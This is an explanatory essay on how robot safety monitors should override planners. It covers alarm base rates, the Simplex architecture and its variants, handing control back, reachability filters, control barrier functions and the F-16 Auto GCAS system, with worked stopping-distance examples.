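# When a Safety Monitor Should Override a Robot's Planner, and Who Decides

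## The planner, the monitor and the rule between them

A robot that works near people usually has a planner and a monitor. The planner proposes what the robot does next, and may be a classical path-finding program, a policy learned from demonstrations, or a large language model. The monitor watches the robot, the scene or the proposed action and gives a warning or a risk score when something looks dangerous. It may be as simple as a laser scanner with a fixed warning distance. When the planner proposes to continue but the monitor gives a warning, a rule must determine what the robot does. Engineers disagree about what that rule should be.

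A mobile robot is carrying a crate towards a doorway. Its planner has chosen a speed and a path through the door. This is the nominal command, the action the robot will carry out if nothing intervenes. The monitor, working from a camera image, returns a score of 0.6 for a possible person just behind the door frame, though it could be a coat on a hook. An arbitration rule uses the score to decide whether to let the nominal command through, change it, or replace it with a fallback such as braking or backing away. Any change, block or replacement is an override, and the later return of control to the planner is the hand-back. Without such a rule, the monitor can only report what it detects. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

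Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, tested a robot in nearly this position. Their Toyota Human Support Robot opens doors for people leaving a building in an emergency and fetches equipment for rescuers. Its vision system looks for people about eight times a second, discards detections below a confidence threshold, and tracks the rest from frame to frame so that it ignores momentary flickers. When a person enters a set zone, the robot abandons its arm's current task and withdraws to a standby position. This worked in 14 of 15 trials in which someone walked through the doorway. In the remaining trial, the person moved fast and left the zone before the arm finished retracting, so the robot briefly resumed its approach and then had to detect the obstruction again. The monitor had detected the person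 and the override had begun, but the robot failed at the hand-back, a step that is easy to overlook when the argument is only about when to stop.

### What a warning can trigger

"Stop or carry on" is too short a menu. The robot at the doorway, or its control software, could:

- ignore the warning, or log it for engineers to read later;
- slow down;
- alter the command, for instance by steering wider around the door frame;
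- switch to another controller, usually a simpler one that engineers have verified;
- stop;
- send the action back to the planner and have it replan;
- escalate, which means passing the case to a person or to a slower, more capable model.

Real robots mix these. A Texas Instruments note on radar sensors (2025) describes a warehouse robot that slows down and sounds an alert when it detects something in an outer zone, and stops when it detects something in an inner zone. An override can also apply to a single request instead of the whole robot. In *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), a robot carrying a box receives a request to open its gripper while it is still driving. The monitor rejects the request, so the gripper stays shut and the robot drives on to its destination.

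Sometimes a milder response is safer than stopping the robot. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A crude rule ("hot object near child") freezes the robot while it is still holding the pan. The paper's preferred design slows the robot, keeps it at least 1.0 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough for an ordinary collision risk, and has it put the pan down somewhere farther away.

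Speed matters here in a way that simple arithmetic brings out. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, works through a warehouse robot whose stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is its speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, d comes to 0.95 metres. If something blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the rule should refuse the command, however confident the planner is. Now run the same formula at 1.0 metre per second. The stopping distance falls to 0.76 metres, which fits. A robot that slows down early for a doubtful doorway may never need to stop at it.

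### Four outcomes and the base rate

Most monitors produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which a warning takes effect. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a safety layer for robots that run on general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude. It has three gates that allow or reject something before it happens: one for the task, one for each action, and one for operations that may be impossible to undo, currently opening the gripper and pouring. Each gate gives a safety score between 0 and 1 and rejects anything at or below its threshold, which is 0.5 for tasks and actions and 0.3 for the operations that are hard to undo. A higher score means safer, so the gate for those operations is, perhaps surprisingly, the most permissive.

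Wherever the threshold sits, each action ends in one of four ways. The counts in the table belong to an example that follows it.

| | The action is hazardous | The action is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A warning takes effect in time | Correct warning (9.5) | False alarm (about 200) |
| No warning takes effect in time | Miss (0.5) | Correct silence (about 9,790) |

The words "in time" matter because a warning that arrives after the crate has hit somebody is a miss, however accurate it was. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a safety check can reach the right decision and still be useless if it takes too long to compute.

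A stricter threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. The severity of this trade-off depends heavily on the base rate, the share of actions that are hazardous. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are hazardous, and its monitor performs respectably, catching 95% of hazards and wrongly flagging 2% of safe actions. On average, the monitor gives 9.5 correct warnings and about 200 false ones, so roughly one warning in 22 is correct.

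In general, if p is the base rate, r the share of hazards that the monitor catches and f the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of warnings that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the share of warnings that are right depends almost entirely on f. For half the warnings in this example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Car warning systems have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that because collisions are rare, most alarms from a sensitive and accurate system will be false.

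The robot should still take its monitor's warnings into account, because a hazard is about 45 times more likely after a warning: one in 22, up from one in 1,000. Many people would happily have a robot pause at a door for a one-in-22 chance of hitting someone, but they might feel differently if each pause blocked a hospital corridor for ten minutes.

The meaning of a published false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of safe actions will, if its errors are independent, raise at least one false alarm in about 64% of harmless runs that are 50 actions long.

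The other is that an override removes the evidence needed to judge it. If the robot brakes and nobody gets hurt, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have worked. Zhu and colleagues could check approved actions against what happened next, but rejected actions never ran, so there were no outcomes to check. Their action and commit gates were between 98% and 100% accurate on the actions they approved, which is good evidence about misses but almost none about false alarms. Simulation allows both outcomes to be compared. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot at many points in each run, then restarted it from the same state with and without an intervention, 128,340 times in all.

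### Hazards and task failures

So far "hazard" has meant possible harm to someone or something. Many monitors instead predict task failure, such as a grasp that will slip, a block that will miss the bowl, or a robot that will run out of time. Much of the recent research on learned robot policies measures how well these monitors work.

A robot can complete its task unsafely or fail at it safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. A robot that gives up at the doorway and sets its crate down has failed safely. Unsafe success occurred in one of Zhu and colleagues' physical tests, when a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 followed an instruction to put an object into water, although the object was a phone. A monitor trained only to predict whether the robot would complete its instruction would have had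 no basis for a warning.

Monitors often detect task failures well in research tests. In one simulated test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that reads the policy's internal activity caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a physical robot working at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports false alarms in 8–9% of successful simulated runs, but the rate rose to 19–37% when several conditions drifted at once.

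The headline numbers overstate how much of this applies to a person in a doorway, partly because failures are much rarer there. In the two main test conditions of *RESCUE*, the robot failed in about 11% and 14% of runs. At similar failure rates, about seven in eight warnings from the monitor in the worked example would be right, instead of one in 22, even with the same error rates. A monitor can therefore look trustworthy on a benchmark with frequent failures and still give mostly false alarms in a building where almost nothing goes wrong.

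Timing differs too. The monitor with the 99% catch rate gave its warning a median of 10 steps after the failure had begun. That may be soon enough to retry a grasp but too late to prevent an injury to someone's hand. Catastrophic safety failures are also rare in real-world robot data, as Kim and colleagues observe, whereas a laboratory can produce hundreds of failed grasps. All 262 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied were simulated runs that hit a time limit. Their work helps show when an alarm is worth acting on, but none of the runs put a person in the robot's way.

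Some lessons probably transfer to hazard monitors. The monitors' thresholds were set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but one simple monitor had a rate of about 7% on new runs. There is no obvious reason to expect a hazard monitor to stay closer to its target. The catch rates, however, need to be measured again in tests that include actual hazards.

### Sensitivity, response and authority

When people complain that a robot "stops too much," the monitor may be too sensitive, the robot may be stopping when it should slow down, or it may stop for good reason but then wait for somebody to restart it. Each problem needs a different fix, and a better threshold solves only the first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that designers specify, for every condition a monitor checks, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the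 event.

In practice, designers can adjust a monitor's sensitivity and the robot's response to an alarm separately. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues kept their monitors' alarms the same and changed only the response. Instead of abandoning the attempt and starting again, the robot made a short scripted recovery movement. The penalty for acting on the alarms fell to a third or less of what it had been, although acting still did not clearly beat leaving the robot alone.

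Authority is the choice that designers most often leave implicit, and it is easiest to see by comparing systems that respond in much the same way. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page for a load-carrying industrial robot, describes a robot that stops until the zone in front of it has been clear for at least two seconds, then drives on without needing anyone's permission. In *RoboAssist* (2026), a humanoid system for assisting surgeons, the top safety layer has a stop that holds until someone outside the system explicitly releases it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) is stricter still. Once a violation halts the robot, the monitor rejects every later action, and the planner cannot override the halt.

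LEASH splits authority between its gates and the planner. The task gate can end a task. The gates that review actions and hard-to-undo operations can only block them. The planner may not override a block, but it decides whether to try another route or give up.

### Five views and where they part

Researchers and engineers have defended at least five rules for deciding whether the planner or the monitor should prevail. Many safety engineers give final authority to a verified monitor, which can take control from the planner and pass it to a verified fallback. Designers of safety filters want the monitor to leave safe commands unchanged and correct unsafe ones as little as possible. Another view is that the robot should act on a warning only when doing so gives better results, on average, than carrying on. Some builders of robots with language-model planners let the monitor block an action but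 leave the planner to decide how to respond. A fifth option, for doubtful cases, is to ask a person or a stronger model.

Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether warnings are accurate and early enough, and whether the robot can stop safely and with little disruption. If the monitor's warnings at the doorway are nearly always correct and come with a metre to spare, and a wheeled robot can brake there without dropping its crate, there is little to lose by letting the monitor override the planner every time. That rule is much harder to defend if one warning in 22 is correct and the robot walks on two legs, because freezing in mid-stride may make it fall on the person it stopped for.

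## The view that a verified monitor must have the last word

Engineers have no practical way to prove that a planner built on a large neural network will always act safely. They can often prove a much narrower claim, for example that a robot braking from a known speed will stop within a known distance. The case for giving a monitor final authority rests on this difference. If the monitor and the fallback are simple enough to verify, and the planner cannot bypass them, the robot will stay within the verified limits whatever the planner does.

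Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the argument in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He restated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) with an example from ordinary programming. A programmer has verified a slow sorting method, bubble sort, but cannot verify a much faster one. The computer can still run the fast program if a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

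A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. If the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, the monitor accepts the command. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The paper also repeats a warning that always picking the safe controller is trivially safe but useless, so the difficulty is to leave the planner in control for as long as possible.

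Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

Why not build three elaborate planners and let them vote? Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, gives the simple model behind his answer. A program's reliability is

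R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is its complexity, E the effort that went into developing it, t the running time and k a constant. Set k, t and C to 1 and the total effort to 10. One program that gets all the effort has a reliability of about 90%. Three independent programs that each get a third of it, and then vote, manage about 83%. But a fallback with a tenth of the complexity reaches 97% on a third of the effort. Real bugs do not follow so neat a formula, but the moral is reasonable: spend on a small core that has to work.

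### When the monitor has to take over

A monitor that intervenes only when the robot is about to touch a wall is too late. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing*, Phan, Yang and colleagues specify when it must take over. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the robot safe from there. At each check, the monitor may leave the planner in control only if the robot is certain to stay in recoverable states until the next check, whatever the planner commands.

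Take a robot with a top speed v of 1.5 metres per second that is heading for a fixed obstacle and brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared. Its monitor checks every Δ = 0.1 seconds, and the brakes start to work τ = 0.1 seconds after an order to stop. Suppose the monitor lets the planner continue. In the worst case, the robot then does the following before it comes to rest:

- it drives at full speed until the next check, covering vΔ = 0.15 metres;
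- it keeps that speed while the order to stop takes effect, covering vτ = 0.15 metres;
- it brakes to a halt, covering v²/(2a) = 0.56 metres.

The monitor must therefore take over at any check that finds the obstacle closer than

d = v(Δ + τ) + v²/(2a) = 0.86 metres

This is the stopping distance from the earlier warehouse example, without the safety margin and with one checking period added.

If the monitor checks only every 0.5 seconds, the distance grows to 1.46 metres, although the brakes and the obstacle are the same. A planner set to turn aside one metre from a shelf would keep control under the fast monitor but lose it on every approach under the slow one. These extra overrides count as false alarms, since the robot would have turned in time, but a better sensor would not prevent them. The engineer has to make the monitor check more often, slow the robot down or fit stronger brakes.

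The robot needs more room when an obstacle is moving. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second could cover 1.4 metres in the 0.95 seconds before the robot comes to rest, which raises the switching distance with the fast monitor to about 2.3 metres.

Phan and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated wheeled robot with a top speed of 28 centimetres per second and a check every half second. They assumed that it could stop instantly, so the monitor only had to keep obstacles out of a circle of radius 14 centimetres. This was hard because the robot's eight narrow distance sensors had blind gaps of 35 degrees between them, where an obstacle's corner could go undetected. The proof covers undetected corners too, provided that engineers know how sharp the corners and how short the obstacles' edges can be. In two simulated worst cases, the robot stopped just as the obstacle was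 about to enter the circle, so the condition was no stricter than necessary.

### A safety proof and 34 crashes

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns this reasoning into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies a planner, a fallback, a set of safe states and a checking period, and the compiler generates the switching code. At each check, the code computes every state the robot could reach within two checking periods under any commands. If any of those states is outside the safe set, the fallback takes over. The check covers two periods because one may pass before the next check and another before the fallback runs.

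For the robot in the worked example, SOTER's rule also gives 0.86 metres when the checking period is 0.1 seconds, because the second period happens to equal the braking delay. When the checking period is 0.5 seconds, the rule gives 2.06 metres, because the fallback might then also run only every half second.

The safety proof assumes nothing about the planner except which commands it could give. It assumes that the fallback runs on time and can keep the robot in the safe set indefinitely from any state in that set. The proof then proceeds from one check to the next. While the fallback is in control, the robot stays safe by assumption. If the planner keeps control at a check, none of its possible commands can take the robot out of the safe set before the next one, and if it loses control, the fallback still has time to act.

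Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on real drones and in simulation. On one course, an open-source autopilot flying alone took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles, while the verified fallback alone took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds. In 104 hours of simulated flight over a city, covering about 1,500 kilometres, the fallback took control 109 times, averting a potential failure each time. The planner was in control more than 96% of the time.

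The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The crashes do not disprove the theorem, because the delays violated one of its assumptions, but about one crash every three hours is a poor record for a system with a safety proof. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. This is plausible, but they left it for later work. Sha had listed timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify, along with protecting the simple component from the complex one's faults.

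Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA state the timing requirement explicitly in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They wrote general proof rules for Simplex, verified them with a proof assistant, and applied them to three tasks for uncrewed aircraft: following another aircraft, avoiding an oncoming one and staying inside a permitted airspace. For the first two, the time between checks must stay below a stated limit. The researchers discovered the limit for following only while doing the proof. The flight computer's builders therefore have a specific number to meet, but the proof does not ensure that they meet it.

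### Checking the fallback while the robot runs

A verified fallback can be hard to come by. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that there is no direct recipe for building one when a machine's dynamics are nonlinear, as an aircraft's are. In their version nobody has to verify the fallback in advance. The monitor checks its plans during operation instead:

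1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the planner's command and should end somewhere safe.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, and checks that repeating the last command forever would also be safe.
4. If the sequence passes, the robot carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the robot carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

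The robot therefore always has a checked escape plan in memory. If it starts with such a plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe sequence, the robot stays safe whatever the planner and the fallback controller produce. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the planner keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves some escape open, the fallback controller finds an escape whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

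In the first of two sets of simulations, robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. With 7 robots, the fallback controller once proposed paths that crossed, and the robots got out safely by following the stored sequence. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the planner's proposals ten times. All 12 reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart; the required minimum was 1.7.

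The second set used simulated F-16s and a neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, there was a collision under the networks alone, while the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex only 1,600, so Black-Box Simplex disturbed their straight paths much less.

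Instead of advance proof, the method depends on fast computing and an accurate simulation. For the seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The F-16s need more computation. The same laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers choose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in that time. A late check is not dangerous, because the stored plan takes over, but if every check were late, the planner's commands would never be carried out.

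### Handing control back

In many Simplex systems, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. This rule is simple to verify, but it can strand the robot. A rule that lets the planner resume can also strand the robot if the fallback only brakes. In the worked example, a robot overridden at exactly 0.86 metres from an obstacle stops 0.15 metres from it. If the planner may resume only with 0.86 metres clear, and the obstacle is fixed, such as a shelf, the robot will stay there until someone moves it.

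SOTER deals with this by also requiring that the fallback can bring the robot from any safe state, within a finite time, into a smaller, safer set of states where no command could do harm for two checking periods. The planner then regains control. To meet this condition, a ground robot would need a fallback that backs away as well as brakes. The NASA rule for returning control to the planner is weaker because it guarantees only that some run of the fallback leads back to a state where the planner may resume.

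Control can also switch too often between the planner and the fallback. If the boundary for hand-back is close to the boundary for taking over, the planner drives at the shelf, the fallback backs off, and the planner drives at the shelf again. Such rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. One way to prevent it is to leave a gap between the boundaries, so that the fallback takes over at 0.86 metres, for example, but returns control only at 1.2. SOTER's battery monitor has a very wide gap. It lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too little for a landing, and lets the mission resume only above 85%. A wide gap keeps the slower controller in charge for longer, and Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose the width.

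Another fix is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in charge for a set period after each switch. The MiR robot that waits for two clear seconds before it drives on follows a similar rule. A dwell time is harmless for the fallback if the fallback can keep the robot safe for that long, but it is dangerous for the planner because the monitor could not intervene until the time ran out. SOTER avoids this problem by returning control to the planner only in states where the planner can do no harm before the next check.

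Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, treat the two switches as different problems. Taking over must be quick, so a neural network trained on past simulated drives scores both controllers for speed and collision risk, and the better score wins. Hand-back can wait, because the fallback is already driving. The system uses the time to simulate 500 possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and scores each step as

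speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty

The penalty grows with each switch and applies only to returning control to the planner, because a penalty on taking control away from it could compromise safety. The planner also never gets control back at an intersection, on a roundabout or during a lane change.

Luo and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. They compared it with one-way switching and with a short-sighted rule that returns control to the planner whenever the planner scores better at the next step.

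| Track | One-way: median time | Short-sighted: median time | Dynamic simplex: median time | Mean hand-backs per run, short-sighted / dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| Suburb | no run finished | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 / 0.7 |
| Freeway | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 / 3.0 |
| Tunnel | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 / 1.5 |

A car that switched to the fallback for good did not complete the suburban track in any of 30 runs, and neither did the fallback alone. Dynamic simplex, which plans the hand-back, made roughly half as many switches as the short-sighted rule on two tracks and over a third fewer on the others, though it was not always faster. Its advantage was larger when the researchers permanently blocked the car's centre camera. The short-sighted rule then failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, against 6 for dynamic simplex.

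Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven method is not verifiable, and expect real systems to add a verified condition for taking over. A learned rule can then decide when to hand back control without weakening the proof, as long as it can choose only among states that the verified check allows.

### Authority outside the model

In their position paper, Kim and colleagues extend the argument to robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many newer robot planners. They want every plan and command to pass through a separate layer that the planner cannot bypass. The layer should share neither parameters nor training objectives with the model, so that engineers can audit and update it independently. Some developers would prefer to train the model itself to be safe. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves a robot's typical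 behaviour, but they worry about unfamiliar scenes where the training fails, because nothing then stops the model's mistake from reaching the motors.

The layer has two gates. A decision gate reviews plans and, when the risk is too high, blocks them and has the planner try again or ask the user. An action gate then limits or alters the commands sent to the motors, usually with a safety filter. Kim and colleagues argue that neither gate can replace the other. A collision check cannot detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. A sensible plan can also become unsafe if somebody bumps the robot partway through.

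Their hot-pan example partly illustrates a risk in their own proposal. The robot froze near the child because the decision gate applied a fixed veto regardless of what the action gate could do. In the preferred design, the monitor still has the last word, but it turns the veto into a keep-out zone that moves with the child. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can confirm that the robot will stay outside the zone. If the action gate can't confirm this, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person.

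The example also shows why two strict gates can be worse than one. If each applies its most cautious rule without accounting for the other, their margins add up and hardly any plan passes. The paper contains no experiments, so the robot's graceful detour is still a design goal.

Existing machine-safety rules also tend to support independent authority, though they do not prescribe Simplex. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires stop controls to take priority over start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, to back up other protection, not replace it. The Regulation strictly limits hand-back too, since releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. For autonomous mobile machines, it adds a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine from a distance, restart it or move it to a safe position. The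 machine must not operate while that function is inactive. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger.

### Hazards that resist a formula

The proofs in this section are about quantities such as distance, speed and battery charge, but many hazards around a robot are of another kind. The robot that put a phone in water did not exceed a speed limit, and a soft toy can end up on a hot stove, one of Kim and colleagues' examples, without a collision. Nobody can list in advance every state in which an object is somewhere it should not be.

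Even the geometric proofs depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The SOTER case study assumed fixed obstacles in known positions, no wind, and accurate position estimates. Black-Box Simplex needs an accurate model of the machine. When such an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, and the robot may show no sign of it.

Defenders of the verified monitor can concede most of this. Sha argued for separating the few properties that must hold from the many that are merely desirable. A guarantee that a robot won't drive into people is worth having even if the robot may still ruin a phone.

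A monitor can also use a crude condition in place of a subtle one. At the doorway, it can treat anything solid as an obstacle and any floor it cannot see as occupied, and keep the robot slow enough to stop short of both. It then doesn't need to tell whether the shape behind the frame is a coat or a person, but the drawback is that the robot also slows down for coats. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The pump has to be safe however often they press the button, and a cap on the dose achieves that without any judgement about how much pain they are in.

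That reply does not help with the phone. For such cases Kim and colleagues rely on the decision gate, which may itself run on a language model, and the argument for giving it the last word is much weaker. A verified monitor can have final authority because its proof holds whatever the planner does. A model that judges whether an object belongs in water has no such proof and may make the same mistakes as the planner. It can still be a useful check, but whether it should overrule the planner depends on how often its warnings are correct.

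## The view that the monitor should correct the command as little as possible

Under Simplex, either the planner or the fallback controls the robot, which is a blunt response when the planner's only mistake is to pass a door frame 10 centimetres too close. Designers of safety filters would have the monitor shift the path by 10 centimetres and leave the rest to the planner, including the destination and the grip on the crate.

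Supporters of this view argue that the planner has information about the task, such as where the crate is going and how soon somebody needs it, while the monitor typically has a few distances and speeds. These may be enough to identify a dangerous command, but they don't show which of the safe commands would be useful. The best guess is therefore the safe command closest to the planner's own. The same reasoning applies to timing. If the robot can carry out its next command and still avoid harm afterwards, intervening now has no benefit, so the monitor should wait until harm would otherwise become unavoidable.

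### Acting at the edge of what is recoverable

A reachability filter takes the point about timing literally. Engineers first define failure, for example as a gap of less than 0.5 metres between the robot and an obstacle. A computer then works backwards from failure:

1. It divides the robot's possible states, here the combinations of gap and speed, into a fine grid and marks the failures.
2. It marks every state from which all available commands lead to a marked state.
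3. It repeats the second step until no new marks appear.

From any unmarked state, the robot can still stay safe. The computation can also give each state x a value:

V(x) = the smallest future value of (gap − 0.5), if the robot makes the best possible manoeuvre from now on

If V is zero or more, the state is recoverable. The filter passes the planner's command unchanged unless that command would push V below zero, in which case it substitutes the manoeuvre that keeps V as high as possible.

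For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle that it cannot steer around, the best manoeuvre is to brake as hard as it can, so V = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a). The robot from the Simplex example travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.56 metres to stop. Ignoring delays, the filter does nothing until the gap is down to 1.06 metres, then brakes fully.

A Simplex monitor checks whether one particular fallback could still save the robot, while the reachability filter checks whether any manoeuvre could. If the robot has room to swerve, the filter therefore leaves the planner in control at distances where a monitor that can only brake would already have taken over. The method can also account for a moving person by marking any state in which, whatever the robot does, some movement by the person could lead to failure.

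The drawback is the amount of computation. A grid with 100 values each for gap and speed has 10,000 states to check, and a grid for a machine that needs six such quantities has a trillion.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

Full braking at the last moment is hard on a crate of glassware. A control barrier function produces a gentler correction by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Call the margin h = d − 0.5, where d is the gap in metres. The rule is

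rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all.

Suppose that the robot can set its velocity directly and that the obstacle is fixed. If the robot approaches at speed u, the margin shrinks at u metres per second, so the rule becomes

u ≤ α(d − 0.5)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the planner commands 1.5 metres per second throughout. At a gap of 3 metres, the limit is 2.5 metres per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 1.0 metre per second, and the filter cuts the command to that speed. The limit falls with the gap and reaches zero at 0.5 metres.

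When the robot can move in more than one direction, the filter chooses the permitted velocity u that minimises

‖u − u_planner‖²

which is the squared distance from the planner's command. Say the planner sends the robot diagonally past a pillar at 1.5 metres per second, which is 1.06 towards the pillar and 1.06 sideways. At a gap of 1 metre, the filter reduces the first component to 0.5 and leaves the sideways component alone. The robot therefore curves around the pillar although nobody programmed a detour.

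The rate constant determines when the correction starts and how strong it is. The table shows a robot approaching a fixed obstacle with a constant command of 1.5 metres per second.

| Rate constant α (per second) | Gap at which slowing starts | Hardest deceleration | Time to go from a gap of 3.5 m to 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 m | 0.75 m/s² | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.7 s |
| 2 | 1.25 m | 3.0 m/s² | 2.5 s |
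| 4 | 0.88 m | 6.0 m/s² | 2.1 s |

A low constant makes the robot creep up to every shelf, while a higher one lets it keep its speed for longer but requires better brakes. A robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared could not follow the last two rows, and its constant should be at most 1.33. It then starts slowing at a gap of about 1.6 metres, compared with 1.06 metres under the reachability filter. The barrier rule needs the extra room because it requires the hardest braking only at the start, and less as the robot slows.

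"As little as possible" can therefore mean two things. The reachability filter intervenes as late as possible and then as hard as necessary. The barrier function makes the smallest change that its rule allows at each moment, but it intervenes sooner and more often.

### A filter that fighter pilots accept

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, is a well-known example of a late, hard override. When an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and hands control back. The pilot is the planner here, and the system replaces the pilot's command completely, much as Simplex would. Auto GCAS still belongs with the minimal filters because it acts so late and because of how its designers ranked their aims.

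*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. The system must stay inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission.

The history of earlier warning systems explains why a collision-avoidance system would put avoiding collisions last. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six such systems without any change in its accident rate. The warnings often sounded too early, and pilots became annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it also sounds in many cases where the pilot was about to change course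 anyway. A system that flies the recovery itself can wait longer, so in this case giving the monitor more authority made fewer false alarms possible.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. It compares that path with a profile of the terrain ahead, which it builds from a digital map and the aircraft's position. The system does not intervene until the predicted path touches the profile, at which point it starts the recovery. Separate integrity monitors check that the system's components are working well enough for an automatic recovery to be safe.

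The designers also needed to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to resent it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. These tests gave the engineers a "nuisance budget," the time between the point when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point when the aircraft can still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots wanted a recovery to be aggressive as well as late.

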